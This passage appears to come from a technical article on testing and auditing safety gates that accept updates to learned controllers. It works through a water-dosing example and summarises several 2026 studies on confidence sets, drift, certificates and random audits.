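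Other tests should leave the true parameter value outside the set. In one experiment, *SafeCommit* omitted the true world from the list of candidates in about 10% of episodes. Unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1% of episodes, and the agent still acted every time. Calibration did not reveal the problem because all the calibration episodes had complete lists. When the true world is missing, the remaining worlds can all imply the same wrong action.

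To find the cause of such a failure, the designer needs a record of the set as well as the decision. The true world may have been missing from the set from the start, or the calibration may have removed it. If it was in the set and the action was still unsafe, the description of what is safe there was wrong. At the waterworks, these three errors are, in order, an assumed range that excludes the true θ, an interval that misses it, and a wrong benefit formula. If the set contained the true world but the agent did nothing, the probes may have been badly chosen, which is a missed improvement rather than a safety failure.

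### Proposals optimized against the gate

A fixed proposal such as a = 1 may never come near the gate's limit. The designer should therefore also test a controller that uses the confidence set to propose the largest increase the gate will accept, which is just under twice the lower end of the interval. This proposal is harmful whenever the lower end is above the true θ, which happens in 2.5% of trials for any positive θ. If the gate used the average rule instead, the same controller would propose just under twice the estimate and do harm in about half the trials.

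A harm rate clearly above 2.5% means the controller's proposals are exploiting an error in the evaluator. Suppose the simulated plant has a penalty of a² but the evaluator assumes a²/2, and θ is 1.0. A proposal of 0.3 still helps, so testing it would not reveal the error, but the optimized proposals do harm in about 71% of trials. This test works only if someone builds the simulator independently of the evaluator, because a simulator that uses the evaluator's formula will repeat its mistake.

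### Drift faster than the allowance

Testing the gate with drift faster than it allows for shows how quickly its protection declines. Suppose the gate allows for a drift of 0.01 per day over a week. The table shows how often the gate accepts a = 1 and the change is harmful by the end of the week, using the starting value of θ that makes this rate highest.

| Actual fall in θ per day | Highest rate of harmful acceptance |
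|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 5.4% |
| 0.03 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 29% |

The gate tolerates a small error in the drift limit fairly well, but a fivefold error removes most of its protection.

The repeating drift in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* follows a smooth wave. If θ swings by 0.4 and back in such a wave, its fastest daily change is 0.4π divided by the cycle length in days, which exceeds an allowance of 0.01 per day whenever the cycle is shorter than about 126 days. A test that measured only the change from one year to the next could show no drift at all.

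*Drift-to-Action Controllers* also shows what a certificate can add once a system is running. Its controller monitors a classifier as the inputs change, and can recalibrate it, retrain it, restore an earlier version or pass cases to people. The certificate is an upper bound on the recent error rate, computed from a random sample of cases whose correct labels arrive later. If the bound exceeds 20%, the controller starts passing cases to people and schedules a stronger repair. The paper compares this controller with the same one without the certificate.

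| Test data | Safety violations, without → with | Total cost, without → with | Steps to recover, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from several hospitals | 7 → 0 | 18.7 → 24.6 | 98 → 62 |
| Pictures in several styles | 11 → 1 | 22.5 → 29.8 | 141 → 88 |
| Photographs with artificial changes | 8 → 0 | 16.8 → 21.2 | 84 → 58 |

A violation is a step at which the true error rate exceeded 20%. The certificate prevented nearly all violations and shortened recovery, but raised cost by 26–32%. The error rate covers only the cases the system answered itself, so handing over difficult cases also lowers it. The safety requirement therefore includes a minimum share of cases the system must answer, so that it can't pass by answering almost none. The main results don't include the share it actually answered.

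That share could matter because the certificate needs many labels. The method's formula requires about 310 labels to bound the error rate below 20% at the hundredth step, even if the classifier got every one right. Until the system has enough labels, it hands cases over. The labels also arrived 50 steps late in these tests, so the certified window always ended 50 steps in the past.

This certificate limits the error rate of whatever classifier is running. It does not compare two classifiers or check whether an update helps across a set of parameter values. A new version with a 15% error rate could pass even if it replaced one with a 5% rate.

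### Accepting after a finite set of trials

Some gates have no parameter set and accept an update once it passes a fixed list of trials. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) use such a gate in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, where simulated humanoid robots learn to recover from pushes. Each update adds a recovery skill and a rule for when to use it. The rule must reject every state recorded during the successful runs that the method protects. The updated controller must then perform the new recovery without help and reproduce every protected run exactly.

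If the simulation is deterministic, this preserves the protected runs. The new skill never starts in any recorded state, so the robot takes the same action at each step and reaches the same next state. The guarantee doesn't extend to other states.

Li and colleagues tested two updates in each of four cases, covering two movements on each of two robots. Of 192 pushes held back for testing, the original controllers recovered from 60 and the updated ones from 122, including all of the original 60. To measure the effect of the protection, they also refitted the rules without the recorded successes. The robots then recovered from 33 pushes that the protected controllers failed, but failed 11 that the protected controllers handled. Eight of the recorded successes also became failures. Results differed widely between cases. Among the held-back pushes, protection led to 13 failures and prevented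 none in one case, while in another it led to nine and prevented six.

One first update passed the list but still broke a recovery that the original controller had managed. The second update restored it, so the final count shows no loss. Li and colleagues had originally allowed no such harm at any stage, and after that run failed they raised the limit to two cases. They fixed the new limit before running two repetitions, both of which stopped after one update. An update could target only pushes from which neither the original nor the current controller recovered, so the method could not target recoveries it had broken itself.

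The trials also kept the robots' mass and friction the same during learning, acceptance and testing, so an update that passed could still do harm on a more slippery floor. A gate that treated friction as a parameter would have had to check slippery floors too. Even at fixed friction, zero losses in 60 independent cases would be compatible with a loss rate of almost 5%. These cases were small variations on a few pushes, so they provide weaker evidence than independent cases would.

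Testing on a wider set of cases can reverse a gate's decision. *UC-Search* (2026) describes a planning method for problems such as restocking a warehouse. Its gate promotes a version only if it meets several conditions on held-out data, including breaking no constraints and beating three comparison methods in every family of cases. One version passed on 80 held-out periods. The method then failed the gate in a larger audit of 200 data sources, specified in advance, where it did worse than two of the three comparison methods. The first result was still correct for the cases it covered.

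### Checking a gate in use

Operators can limit their initial risk by handing over one kind of decision at a time. Woydt and Zuercher (2026), in *Certified Policy Optimisation for Nested Causal Bandits via PAC-Bayes Risk*, propose this for decisions on different timescales, where a slow strategic choice sets the conditions for faster ones. Each level switches from the existing controller to the learned one when historical data can certify a gain, whether or not the other levels have switched. The certificate is a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on expected risk calculated from performance on past data and a penalty for how far the learned policy's distribution has moved from one fixed beforehand. In their experiments on a hierarchical causal model, the bound tightened as data accumulated.

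At the waterworks, the slow decision might be which reservoir outlet to use each month, and the fast decision might be the daily dose. The company could let the learned controller set the dose while staff still choose the outlet. If the controller later chooses the outlet too, the plant may receive different water, so the operators should check the dosing certificate again. An expected gain is also a weaker guarantee than a gain at every θ in the set.

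Once changes are running, random audits can find errors that the gate's own calculations miss. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) uses them in a power-grid checker that tests whether losing any one component would overload the others. The checker scores every possible loss with a fast approximation, then runs the full calculation on the cases scoring above a threshold and on a random sample. It uses the sample to set the threshold and bound the remaining risk. Because it certifies the grid settings that a controller proposes, the controller can be replaced without changing the checker. The researchers have tested it with an ordinary economic controller, but not yet with a trained one.

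The water company could audit accepted changes by returning to the old dose on randomly chosen days and comparing the results. If it audited 20 randomly chosen changes and all of them helped, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of accepted changes do harm.

Checking coverage is harder because the company never observes θ itself. If it repeats the dosing trials, the new estimate will fall inside the old 95% interval only 83% of the time, even when the gate works perfectly and θ hasn't moved, because the new estimate has its own error. The correct check is whether the two estimates differ by more than 0.554, which should happen in 5% of repetitions.

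New trials can also reveal missed improvements without any risk. Suppose later evidence narrows the interval for θ to [0.9, 1.1]. The increase of 1.5 that the gate refused would then have a benefit of at least 0.225. If θ hasn't changed since the refusal, the company can count that increase as a missed improvement and offer it to the gate again.
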